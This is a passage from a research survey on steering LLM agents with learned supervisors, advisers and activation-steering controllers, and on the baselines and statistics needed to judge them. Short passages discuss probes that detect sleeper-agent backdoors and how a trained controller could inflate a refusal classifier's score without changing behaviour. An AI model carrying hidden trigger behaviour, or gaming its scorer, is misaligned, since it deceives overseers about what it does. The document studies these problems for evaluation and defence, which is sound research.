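Token-level reinforcement learning trains a controller that may act hundreds of times in one reply. An agent that searches the web or repairs software works in larger steps, each with some reasoning and one tool call. Its supervisor may intervene only once or twice per task, and an intervention's effect may not show until the task ends, many steps later. The supervisor has to learn both when to intervene and what to write, and improving either can raise the score.

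### How the steering agent works

Shen and colleagues built their supervisor to correct goal drift, in which an agent pursues a temporary subgoal at the expense of the task. In one of their examples, the first search identifies the actress needed to answer the question, but the agent runs three more searches on the same film. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search engine, and the supervisor is the newer Qwen3-8B.

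After each step, the supervisor makes a cheap judgement. Its prompt contains the question and the agent's history, and asks whether the agent's next action will strongly influence the outcome. The answer is a single token, yes or no, with log-odds

z = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The system then intervenes with probability

σ(z − log(τ/(1 − τ)))

where σ is the same squashing function as in LiSeCo and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. If "yes" is four times as probable as "no", the system intervenes 80% of the time at τ = 0.5, 50% at τ = 0.8 and 17% at τ = 0.95.

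To intervene, the same model reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences. It is prompted to suggest something the agent can do at once, such as running an exact search query. The agent sees the note only for its next action. The yes-or-no judgement takes about 0.3 seconds, while the note takes about 30 seconds because the supervisor generates some 1,800 tokens to produce it.

Training compares different continuations of the same state. The procedure returns to a state from an earlier run, samples four notes, and lets the frozen agent finish the task twice after each note and twice without one. Let R_j be the average reward after note j, and b the average without a note. The measured importance of the state s is

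q(s) = ¼ Σ |R_j − b|

A ranking loss trains the yes-or-no judgement to score states with a high q above states with a low one. The notes train by policy gradient, each with the advantage

A_j = (R_j − m) / d

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the four R_j and b together. Suppose b = 0.4 and the notes lead to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Then q = 0.25, and the advantages are about 1.5, 0.7, −0.5 and −1.3. Training makes the first two notes more likely and the other two less likely.

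The runs are identical up to the note, so a difference in reward is much easier to attribute than when one score covers hundreds of interventions. But the method needs a lot of computation, because each task can use six states with ten continuations each, which adds up to more than a million continuations over 300 batches of 64 tasks.

The timing judgement learns where a note changes the outcome, for better or worse. Because q uses an absolute value, it is as high at a state where every note ruins a good run as at one where every note rescues a bad run. Chance also raises q. If notes have no effect at some state and the agent succeeds half the time, q still averages 0.375 when each average uses only two continuations. At a state where the agent otherwise always fails but one note in four always rescues it, q is only 0.25. The ranking therefore favours states with an uncertain outcome, whether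 or not a note is useful there.

### Results on search tasks

Shen and colleagues tested the supervisor on seven question-answering benchmarks. They compared it with a planner, which advises the agent once at the start, and a verifier, which can reject the agent's final answer. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and with a judge model, which marked whether the two agreed in meaning. Without supervision, the agent averaged 42.70 on F1 and 47.09 with the judge, and took 6.4 turns per task.

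| Supervision | Change in F1 | Change with judge | Agent's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, untrained | +1.0 | +2.3 | 8.0 |
| Planning, reinforcement learning | +3.2 | +1.2 | 8.8 |
| Verification, untrained | −1.1 | −0.7 | 7.8 |
| Verification, reinforcement learning | +2.2 | +0.9 | 6.8 |
| Steering, untrained | +1.84 | +1.60 | 6.5 |
| Steering, imitation | +1.37 | +2.20 | 6.2 |
| Steering, reinforcement learning | +6.66 | +6.77 | 6.2 |

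The supervisor trained by reinforcement learning intervened 0.93 times per task. Its gain is almost the same on F1 and the judge's score, so it doesn't come from matching the wording of the reference answers. For planning, however, training raised F1 but lowered the judge's score. The imitation version was fine-tuned on sampled notes that had beaten the unsteered continuations. It did not clearly improve on the untrained supervisor, which suggests that learning from unsuccessful notes matters too.

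The trained supervisor also improved agents it had not been trained with. It raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B from 33.14 to 48.92, Mistral-7B from 27.58 to 39.59 and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 35.35 to 41.27, while the untrained supervisor brought only small gains. On harder questions that required live web search, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.3% on Frames and from 16.8% to 23.8% on GAIA, and stayed at 49.5% on xBench-DeepSearch. The web tests did not include an untrained supervisor, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from training the supervisor and how much from simply having one.

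### A stronger model behind the agent

The gain could come simply from putting a better model in charge, since a supervisor that writes the agent's next query is already doing part of the agent's job. The planner and verifier also use Qwen3-8B, with the same training method and data, which controls for the supervisor's strength in the comparison of advice given before, during and after the work. But Shen and colleagues did not test how well Qwen3-8B would do if it ran the searches itself, nor did they train the agent.

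The Caddie method gives better evidence on this point because its adviser and agent start as the same 4-billion-parameter model. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained the adviser by reinforcement learning, using the frozen agent's eventual success as the reward. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone and 23.3% with advice from an untrained copy of itself. Advice from Kimi K3, a much stronger model, raised the agent's success rate to 29.1%, while advice from the trained adviser raised it to 46.9%. The same adviser also raised Kimi K3's own success rate from 38.6% to 51.0%.

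A strong adviser is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. Training the agent gave 49.7%, slightly better than training an adviser for it, but adding a trained adviser to the trained agent gave 63.6%. The gains were smaller when the agent had to search Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages. One adviser also lowered a larger model's success on an unfamiliar web-search benchmark from 48.8% to 44.5%.

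Caddie trains only the content of the advice. During training, the adviser intervenes at a randomly chosen step, and in the tests the agent decides when to request advice, up to three times. The 25-point gain on MuSiQue therefore doesn't come from training the adviser to choose when to intervene.

### Timing and content

Shen and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. When they lowered the threshold until the supervisor intervened as often as possible, the gain rose from 6.66 to 17.11 points. At that setting the supervisor writes a note at every step and no longer chooses when to intervene, so the larger gain comes from the notes.

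Selective timing saves time, since one note and six quick judgements take about half a minute, while six notes would take three minutes. A sixth of the notes yields 39% of the gain. The gain per note was highest when notes were rare, which Shen and colleagues take as evidence that the supervisor learned to pick the most influential states. But diminishing returns could produce the same pattern if the first note in a task usually helps more than the sixth, regardless of when it is given. Placing the trained notes at random steps, equally often, would distinguish between the two explanations.

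In their multi-agent experiment, five agents (a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer) pass work to one another, and the supervisor can attach a note to a handoff or send the work back. The table splits the seven benchmarks into four that need several facts per question and three that need only one.

| Supervisor | Change in F1 | Several facts | One fact | Interventions | Agents' turns |
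|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, selective | −1.04 | +1.3 | −4.1 | 3.37 | 13.5 |
| Trained, selective | +3.90 | +8.2 | −1.8 | 2.67 | 10.4 |
| Untrained, every handoff | −7.14 | −0.8 | −15.7 | 10.19 | 24.1 |
| Trained, every handoff | +5.34 | +10.6 | −1.6 | 6.00 | 11.9 |

Steering at every handoff again beat selective steering, though it needed more than twice as many interventions. On the single-fact questions, the trained supervisor did slight harm. A supervisor with good timing should leave those questions alone, but selective steering did just as much harm there as steering at every handoff.

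### Learned timing against simple triggers

Shen and colleagues did not include a hand-written trigger among their baselines. They could have tested one that intervened at fixed intervals, at random steps, or whenever the agent repeated a search. The repeated-search trigger would catch the drift in their own example.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small critic to predict whether a run would fail, and it rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on 100 questions from HotPotQA.

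| When the system intervenes | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on half of the steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic predicts failure (threshold 0.6) | 51.0% |
| When the critic predicts failure (threshold 0.7) | 54.0% |

With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the critic is not reliably better than the random rule or the "after step 5" rule. All of them did worse than leaving the agent alone. The change in the success rate is

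p·r − (1 − p)·d

where p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. In a pilot on household tasks in a text-based simulator, p was 89%, r 12% and d 56%, which gives a gain of 4.5 points. With the same r and d, intervention would do harm if fewer than 82% of runs were failing to begin with.

Perfect timing, meaning intervening only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by less than eight points, to 64.7%. The gain is small because the agent still doesn't know what to do instead after an action is undone. Good timing can help more when the content of the intervention is better.

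In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had language models play students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. They varied the timing and content of reminders separately and measured how quickly the models fell out of character. Reminders triggered by detected drift worked no better than reminders on a fixed schedule (p = 0.769), even though the triggered ones came more often. Reminders with fixed wording slowed the drift by 22% to 38%. Instructions that named the behaviour the model had dropped slowed it by 87%, but the researchers tested these only with triggered timing.

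*Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also provides evidence for timing interventions according to the model's state. Its method keeps a running total of signs that the model is relying on a stereotype, and intervenes when enough have accumulated. On questions where the text gives the answer, accuracy was 90.1% with this trigger and 82.9% with a fixed interval. The trigger also intervened less often (0.60 times per question against 1.00). Much of its advantage came from not disturbing reasoning that was going well. However, an engineer can write this kind of rule by hand.

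For coding agents, an even simpler rule does well. PAUSE blocks the agent's first attempt to edit the source code, has a stronger model write one repair plan from what the agent has found so far, and then lets the agent continue. In 500 recorded runs, the median first edit came 60% of the way through. Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *PAUSE* that this method solved more tasks than LivePlan, which asks for advice when rules detect repetition or stagnation, at a similar cost. It did about as well as a system whose overseer reviews the work periodically, while spending only 11% to 15% as much on advice. A plan came too early if the agent had investigated little, and too late if it had already built on its own changes. Nobody has compared the first-edit rule with a trained trigger.

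Some triggers are partly learned and partly hand-designed. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a language model proposes readable conditions, such as the agent writing that it is "stuck" while the current test fails, and a search over fixed grids sets the thresholds. Labels for training a trigger are hard to obtain. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) found that small models asked to judge when to step in kept delaying, and that frontier models matched human choices only roughly. Simple thresholds on an agent's accumulated frustration stayed on once crossed, because the frustration estimate never fell back. Shen and colleagues' training method has the advantage of not needing such labels, because it compares steered and unsteered continuations.

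### Choosing among steering policies for coding agents

A supervisor can also choose among activation-steering settings instead of writing notes. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds on TACT, a method that steers coding agents away from overthinking and acting too hastily. One version, Cap, measures the activations along two directions and clips any value more than k standard deviations from normal. Another, Gate, moves each such value back by λ times its distance from that limit. Eight values of k or λ give eight candidate policies, and the learner picks one at every turn as the agent works through a series of tasks.

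This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options and sees the result only of what it chose. Here the result is even less informative, because the learner gets one total reward at the end of a task that may last from 10 to more than 200 turns. The usual measure of success is regret:

Regret = max_k Σ r(t, k) − E[Σ r(t, A_t)]

where r(t, k) is the reward that policy k would earn at turn t and A_t is the learner's choice. The first term is the total for the best fixed policy, picked in hindsight.

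Low regret shows that the learner did about as well as the best constant setting, but it does not show that adapting helped. Luan and colleagues tried five strengths of Gate on four software-repair tasks. The best single strength solved two tasks, and choosing the best strength for each task would have solved three. If each solved task earns one unit of reward, a learner that solved two would have zero regret, and one that solved three would have a regret of −1. A bound that keeps regret small therefore does not guarantee that the learner will solve a third task.

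Their algorithm uses hints, which are predictions of each policy's reward at the current turn. A hand-written formula computes them from how close the steered activations would stay to their normal range. During a task, the learner favours policies with a high total of scores from past tasks and hints so far. At the end, it corrects its scores using the difference between the real reward and the sum of the hints. Suppose it used one policy for ten turns, the hints added up to 6 and the reward was 5. If the probability of using that policy throughout was 0.25, the correction is (5 − 6)/0.25 = −4. Dividing by the probability makes up for the tasks in which the policy was not used throughout, so the correction is right on average.

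If the learner switched policies during the task, it makes no correction, because it has no way to assign credit between them. It therefore learns from the final reward only which setting is good overall, and any turn-to-turn changes in its behaviour come from the hand-written hints. If all eight versions of Cap are scored against the same symmetric range, the hints never favour a looser cap over a tighter one. They can strengthen or weaken the learner's preference for tight caps but cannot reverse it.

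Luan and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than √(KV), plus a smaller term that is roughly logarithmic in the number of turns. K is the number of policies and

V = Σ_b L_b Σ_t max_k (r(t, k) − m(t, k))²

adds up the squared errors of the hints m over the turns t of each task b, weighted by the task's length L_b. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on √(KV) in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Better hints therefore tighten the guarantee. But the proof assumes that the rewards are fixed in advance, whereas steering a real agent at one turn changes everything that follows.

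The guarantee is also too weak to matter on small benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, and Luan and colleagues limited each to 128 turns, so the total reward cannot exceed 11,392. Even with perfect hints, the bound for the simpler version of the algorithm is about 25,000 once its constants are filled in.

The measured results are more encouraging. The agent used Qwen3.5-27B. EXP3 is a standard bandit method that keeps one policy for a whole task and does not use the hints.

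| Steering | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Cap, fixed | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Cap, EXP3 | 62.0% | 31.5% |
| Cap, with hints | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Gate, fixed | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| Gate, EXP3 | 58.0% | 27.0% |
| Gate, with hints | 63.0% | 32.6% |

For Cap, the learner with hints solved 15 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified than fixed steering did, and two more of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2. Learning from rewards alone, as EXP3 does, gave almost no improvement. The gain seems to come from the hints, so it would be due to a state-dependent rule at least as much as to learning.

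The fixed settings were the ones TACT's developers had reported as best, but Luan and colleagues had to rebuild TACT from its description. They did not run all eight candidates separately on the full benchmarks, so the table does not include the best fixed policy, against which they define regret. A different fixed setting might have matched the learner.

The paper measures regret itself only in simulations. After 100 million turns with perfect hints, the adaptive algorithm had a regret of about 55,000, and the better version of EXP3 had about 287,000. One policy has the highest expected reward on every task in these simulations, so they test how fast a learner finds that policy, and switching between policies gains little.

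### OLIVIA

In *OLIVIA*, the learner picks the agent's next tool directly. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, kept the language model frozen and replaced only the step in which it chooses a tool. The learner takes the model's last-layer activation u just before that choice and scores each tool a by

θ_a·u + α √(uᵀ A_a⁻¹ u)

The first term is the tool's expected reward, which a linear regression estimates from past results. The second is a bonus for tools rarely tried in similar states, where A_a records the states in which tool a was tried and α scales the bonus. If u is always the single number 1, the bonus after n trials is α/√(1 + n). With α = 0.5, a tool with an expected reward of 0.4 after 24 trials scores 0.5, while an untried tool with an expected reward of 0.1 scores 0.6 and is chosen.

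The learner starts from the model's representation of each tool's name and updates after every step. The table gives the F1 of the chosen tools against the reference list, using Qwen3-4B. ReAct is the same agent without learning, and CLIN keeps written notes from earlier tasks.

| Method | ToolBench | TaskBench | TaskBench-MM | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.520 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.272 |
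| Plain bandit | 0.348 | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.242 |
| CLIN | 0.553 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.307 |
| OLIVIA | 0.585 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.366 |

OLIVIA beat the agent without learning on all four benchmarks, and it beat CLIN on three. The plain bandit did worse than the agent without learning. Its scores were identical with a second language model, so it apparently takes no input from the model's activations. In these tests, learning helped only when the choice depended on the state.

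OLIVIA has a much easier learning problem than the other supervisors, because it gets a reward at every step for choosing a tool on the reference list. A company deploying an agent on new tasks would have no such list. Even with the list, learning can be slow. After more than 900 tasks, the agent's first three choices on a request to create a short web link were still film and television tools, before it found the three right ones. In Yu and colleagues' synthetic test with known rewards, the learner chose the best action 98% of the time when it got feedback at every step and 36% of the time when it got feedback only at the end.

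## What comparisons would show that a learned controller adds power

A learned controller can beat its baseline without choosing interventions well. It may have a better steering vector, steer more strongly, or have been tuned over more settings. It may react to the model's state in a way that a one-line rule could copy. It may improve only the format of answers, or exploit a mistake in the scorer. A convincing test has to include comparisons that could rule out each of these explanations.

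### Four versions of one intervention

The basic design separates adapting from learning. It needs four controllers, shown here with invented accuracy scores.

| | Hand-designed | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | one vector at one tuned strength: 60% | one intervention trained on the reward: 66% |
| State-dependent | a written rule: 67% | a trained policy: 69% |

The trained policy scores 9 points higher than the hand-designed constant, but training the constant gains 6 points and writing a rule gains 7, so comparing only the policy with the hand-designed constant would overstate what a learned controller adds. The policy's 2-point lead over the rule shows the benefit of training a controller that adapts, and its 3-point lead over the trained constant shows the benefit of making a trained intervention adaptive. A learned controller adds power only if both leads are real. If the benefits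 of training and adapting simply added up, the policy would score 73%. It scores 4 points less because the rule and the trained constant fix some of the same errors.

The four scores are comparable only if all four controllers have the same available actions, data and tuning budget. The policy of Cho and colleagues, for example, can pick any of about 16,000 features at one layer. The trained constant must be able to pick any of those features too, and then keep it. One way to build this constant is to train the same policy network on the same rewards with a blank vector as input. Because the input is always the same, the network can only learn which choice works best on average.

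Training a controller on a blank input does not find the best constant strength for every method. Hegazy and colleagues train their gate on equal numbers of harmful prompts, labeled 1, and benign prompts, labeled 0. With a blank input, the gate would learn to output 0.5 regardless of which strength works best, so the constant baseline needs a separate search over strengths.

A comparison uses equal data when the learned controller and the hand-designed rule get the same prompts and the same number of scored replies. CRL trained for 1,000 updates on batches of 8 questions, so a rule in the same test could use 8,000 scored replies to choose its settings.

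The tuning budget counts every layer, strength, threshold and random seed tried before picking the best. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 30 settings, and each setting has its own validation sample of 200 questions. The best setting will score about 7 points above the average by chance. Testing that setting on new questions removes this bias, but a method that gets more attempts still has a better chance of finding a setting that really is good.

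Existing experiments cover some of the comparisons in the table. Wang and colleagues kept the direction of GPT-6 Astra's edit and trained its strength, which compares a hand-designed state-dependent controller with a learned one. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two learned versions by training gated and constant vectors in the same way. The looping Qwen model would be a good setting for testing all four controllers. Astra's edit could be the rule, and the trained "sensing vector" could be the policy. The hand-designed constant would be Astra's direction at one tuned strength, and the learned constant would be a vector trained at the same two layers.

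### Stronger baselines

Constant steering looks weak if its vector is poorly built. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much steering success depends on the activations used to build the vector. The researchers steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, which were eleven ordinary concepts to mention (such as coffee), seven styles, refusal, and nonsensical answers. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model found the target in it and the text remained readable. They searched the same range of layers and strengths each time and changed only the text and the position that supplied the activations. The table gives average success rates.

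| Text that the model reads | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source of steering vectors has a success rate 2.4 times that of the worst. A controller using the best vector could therefore beat constant steering with the worst vector by 28 points, even if none of the controller's decisions helped. This is a concern for Weighted Activation Steering because it and the methods it was compared with each used a different vector.

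Answers that already display the behaviour gave the weakest vectors. Ye and colleagues think a good vector comes from just before the model produces the behaviour, when the activations reflect what it is about to do. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as naming a word's opposite, where the relevant computation is largely over once the answer appears. Vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it. When they removed the pre-answer direction from vectors built on instructions, questions and answers, success fell by 8 to 22 points. Similarly, in Poupart and colleagues' grid game, activations recorded after the choice of route did not control the choice.

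Pre-answer activations also contain unrelated information about the question and the chat format. To remove it, Ye and colleagues subtract the activation for the same prompt ending without the earlier instruction and examples, a method they call tail subtraction. For the target "dog", both prompts end with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", but only one includes a request for sentences about dogs. The table compares three vectors, each an average over many prompts.

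| Model | Target prompts only | Minus contrasting prompts | Minus matching endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

These are the best scores over the whole grid of settings, so a vector with settings fixed in advance would probably do worse. Vectors from just before the answer still scored higher than answer-only vectors when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others.

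*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors from seven types of prompt and found that none was clearly best. The type of prompt may matter less than the point in the text where the activations come from. All seven types worked on average, but they often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. A controller could improve results by switching steering off for those inputs, so a test should report how many answers each method corrects and how many it makes wrong.

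Another baseline needs no training or labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models with the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. They chose each neuron based on what activates it and what it contributes to the output. These vectors steered about as well as trained methods.

The test also needs a prompt and an adapter as baselines, each developed with the same examples and the same number of attempts as the controller. The effect of each already depends on the input. If they match the learned controller, a separate network adds no power on that task, though it may still be easier to adjust or remove. Adding the controller to the best prompt would show whether it improves on the prompt alone.

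### Probes, random pushes and replayed actions

A trained policy should also have to beat a threshold on a simple probe that takes the same activations as input. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic tested such probes on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Probes built from a few generic pairs of sentences detected the coming misbehaviour well across several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic leaves open whether they would work on deception that arose naturally.

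A rule can use a probe like this to decide when to steer, but the rule needs a steering vector from elsewhere. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but somebody who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

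A learned controller should be compared with random directions because almost any large intervention disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may stop the unwanted behavior. On HarmBench, amplifying a random feature gave about half of CRL's gain. One random direction is too few, since it may be unusually good or bad. With 19 random directions, each causing the same KL divergence as the vector under test, a vector no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of performing best.

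For a controller that intervenes only occasionally, the equivalent control is random timing. Shen and colleagues' supervisor sends about one note per task. In the control, the same trained supervisor would write the same number of notes, but at random steps. If those steps were drawn evenly from the whole task, the supervisor could beat the control just by having learned to intervene early. It is better to draw them from the step numbers the supervisor chose on other tasks. The control then has the same mix of early and late notes, so any remaining advantage must come from matching the timing to the task.

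The same idea applies to every action a controller takes. A researcher can record the interventions made on one prompt and replay them on another prompt from the same task. The vectors, strengths and order stay the same but no longer depend on the current state.

In the earlier example with harmful and harmless prompts, a controller that always identified the type used strength 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and scored 0.925. Replaying those strengths on random prompts lowers the score to 0.6125, because they suit the prompt only half the time. A controller that had learned to use strength 1 on every prompt would score 0.70 either way.

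A large drop does not prove that adapting beats a constant. In this example the drop is 0.31, while the controller beats the best constant by 0.225. The replay exaggerates the benefit of adapting because it sometimes applies strength 2 to a harmless prompt, which the best constant never does. The test therefore needs both the replay and the tuned constant.

Replays need care when replies differ in length. The researcher can swap actions between prompts whose replies are similar in length, to test whether the prompt matters, or shuffle the actions within each reply, to test whether their order matters. CRL would be worth testing this way because its choices on HarmBench varied so little.

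A final control is to average the vectors that the controller added on its training prompts and add this average at every token. If the average works as well as the controller, training has found a good direction, and the controller's variation around it contributes nothing.

### What the scores measure

A controller can raise a multiple-choice score by making the model produce a valid letter. On MMLU, constrained decoding recovered most of CRL's gain without any steering. CRL probably ran without the constraint in that comparison, because its score, 55.55%, also appears in a table where the unsteered model scores 52.23%, close to that model's unconstrained accuracy. A cleaner test would apply the constraint to both the steered and unsteered models and retune the controller, because Cho and colleagues found that the best layers for steering differ with and without the constraint.

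When a classifier supplies the reward, a different classifier or human readers should supply the final score. Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests, and the classifier mistakes 2% of its other replies for refusals. The measured refusal rate is then 41.2%. If the controller learns to produce wording that raises this error rate to 10%, the measured refusal rate rises to 46%, although the model refuses no more often than before. CRL's gain on HarmBench could be inflated in this way.

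Scores and quality can move in opposite directions. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* rated replies both by a grading instruction and by their general quality. When steered away from automated grading, the model would give a better answer that earned a lower score. A controller trained only on scores from the grading instruction would learn to avoid such answers.

In the same experiments, steering towards automated grading made the model less agreeable and more Machiavellian in open-ended replies. A multiple-choice personality test showed the same changes, but less strongly. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

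A test of a controller that acts at every token should include long written replies, because the risk of error grows with length. If steering had a 0.2% chance of causing a serious error at each token, it would cause one in 0.2% of one-letter answers and 45% of 300-token answers. The test should check the replies' facts and reasoning as well as the target behaviour.

Testing on unseen tasks shows whether the controller learned something that applies beyond its training set. The test should hold out whole kinds of task, because new questions from the same benchmark share its format and style. Shen and colleagues did this when they moved their supervisor from a local copy of Wikipedia to live web search. The constant and the rule must be tested on the same tasks without further tuning, since they may transfer better than the learned controller.

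The comparison should also include inputs designed to fool the controller. For a refusal gate, these would include harmful requests in harmless-looking language and harmless requests about alarming subjects. An attacker should be able to revise prompts after seeing how the whole system responds, and should get as many attempts against the constant and the rule as against the learned controller. Cho and colleagues say their HarmBench result can't be compared with published attack rates without a standard attack of this kind and a separate evaluator.

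### Comparing at equal side effects

The most informative way to compare a learned controller with constant-strength steering is to run each at many strengths and plot the benefit against the damage. Suppose the controller makes a model refuse 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while constant-strength steering makes it refuse 70% and 5%. The controller is not clearly better, because constant-strength steering might reach 85% and 10% at a higher strength. A method is better if it gives more benefit at every level of damage. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much damage the user will accept.

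A cheaper method gives every controller the same KL budget, ε. With the approximation from Policy Gradient Steering, ½α²vᵀFv for a small push αv, the strength that uses up the budget is

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

F is the Fisher matrix, computed from gradients with respect to the activation h:

F = E[∇_h log π(a | o) · ∇_h log π(a | o)ᵀ]

For a language model, o is the text so far and a is the next token. The average runs over many texts and over tokens drawn from the unsteered model.

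In the three-number example from the introduction, the model starts its reply with "Sure" 73% of the time and "Sorry" 27% of the time. The two token vectors differ by (0, 0, 2), so F is zero everywhere except its bottom-right entry, which is 0.73 × 0.27 × 2², or about 0.79.

For v = (0.6, 0, −0.8), vᵀFv is 0.8² × 0.79, or about 0.50, so a budget of ε = 0.1 gives α = √(0.2/0.50), or about 0.63. For the vector (0.8, 0, −0.6), the same budget gives about 0.84. At a strength of 1, the first vector seems more effective because it cuts the probability of "Sure" to 35%, while the second cuts it to 45%. At their matched strengths, both cut it to 50%, so the first vector seemed more effective only because it was pushing harder.

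The exact KL divergence at those strengths is 0.12, so the approximation is slightly off even here. The formula gives no finite strength for a vector such as (0, 1, 0), which changes neither score, because vᵀFv is then zero. Poupart and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when one of their LoRA fits had a value near zero, which made LoRA's KL divergence unusually variable. The strength set by the formula does not depend on which strength scores best, so no method gains from extra tuning of its strength.

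A state-dependent controller has no single strength α to adjust, so the researcher can run it, measure its average KL divergence and multiply all its strengths by the same number until the average reaches the budget ε. Rescaling may disrupt a policy that learned to choose features at one particular strength, as CRL's did. Such a policy needs retraining for each budget.

The KL budget should cover the whole reply. The reply's KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, over text sampled from the steered model. With a budget of 2 for 200 tokens, a constant steering strength could use 0.01 at every token, while a controller that acts on only ten tokens could use 0.2 at each. Because the divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, the controller could steer about 4.5 times as strongly at those tokens. If it picks the right ten, this is a legitimate advantage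 of adapting. Comparing it with steering at randomly chosen tokens under the same budget would test whether it does.

Controllers with equal KL can do different amounts of harm. Changing "Sure" to "Certainly" can add as much KL as changing a correct number to a wrong one. A KL budget therefore complements direct tests of accuracy, fluency and refusals of harmless requests.

### How many questions a small gain needs

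All the methods should answer the same questions, so that the analysis can ignore those on which two methods are both right or both wrong. Let q be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and d the difference in accuracy. The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (q − d²) / d² ≈ 7.84 q / d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting a true gain of size d.

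CRL's lead over constrained decoding on MMLU was 0.36 points, so d = 0.0036. If exactly one method is right on 5% of questions, the test needs

7.84 × 0.05 / 0.0036² ≈ 30,000 questions

In a sample of that size, the methods would disagree on 1,500 questions, with CRL right on about 804 of them and constrained decoding on 696. MMLU's test set has only about 14,000 questions, so the smallest gain it could reliably detect is 0.53 points. It could reliably detect a gain of 0.36 points only if the methods disagreed on no more than about 2.3% of questions.

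The 5% rate of disagreement is an assumption, and the number of questions needed depends heavily on it. At 10%, the test would need 60,000 questions. A small pilot can measure the rate before the main test. Giving each method its own set of questions would require far more, roughly 300,000 per method at about 55% accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar questions, such as variants of one template, and ten such questions may give little more information than one. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as the word overlap that Shen and colleagues used, the variance of the per-question difference between the methods replaces q − d².

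Larger gains take far fewer questions to confirm. A 5-point gain with 20% disagreement needs about 620. Measuring how much the benefits of training and adapting overlap takes more questions, because it uses all four scores in the design. If the errors in those scores were independent, it would take twice as many questions as comparing two scores at the same precision.

Showing that the training method works reliably takes repeated training runs, not just more test questions, because another run may produce a better or worse controller. Over three runs, CRL averaged 55.37% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. This average is 0.18 points above the constrained baseline of 55.19%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.58 if the baseline is treated as exact. Three runs are too few to distinguish such a small gain from no gain.

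Testing a controller on many tasks also raises the risk of a false positive. If the controller has no effect on any of eight independent tasks, there is still a 34% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Researchers should name the main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold for each task.

### How existing studies compare

The table compares Weighted Activation Steering, CRL, the steering agent and Policy Gradient Steering on these controls. "Absent" means a study's main comparisons leave the control out, and a dash means the control does not apply. Policy Gradient Steering is not a state-dependent controller, but the table includes it because its controls are the most complete.

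Several marks need explaining. Hegazy and colleagues compared their gate with a constant and a rule, but used different vectors and little tuning. They measured damage to other abilities, though at only one strength per method. Cho and colleagues tested fixed features in a separate paper, and compared CRL with constrained decoding and fine-tuning only on MMLU. They also scored CRL with the same reward they trained it on, which was an answer key on MMLU, BBQ and GSM8K and a refusal classifier on the safety tasks. Shen and colleagues matched the number of notes rather than their side effects. Their untrained supervisor is a kind of hand-designed controller, but much more complicated than a threshold. Policy Gradient Steering needs no separate evaluator, because its rewards depend directly on the moves played.

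The evaluations of all three state-dependent controllers share the most serious gaps. None was compared with a constant intervention trained on the same signal, with replayed actions, or with borrowed timing. Without those comparisons, a gain could come from learning a generally useful intervention and applying it regardless of the model's state.

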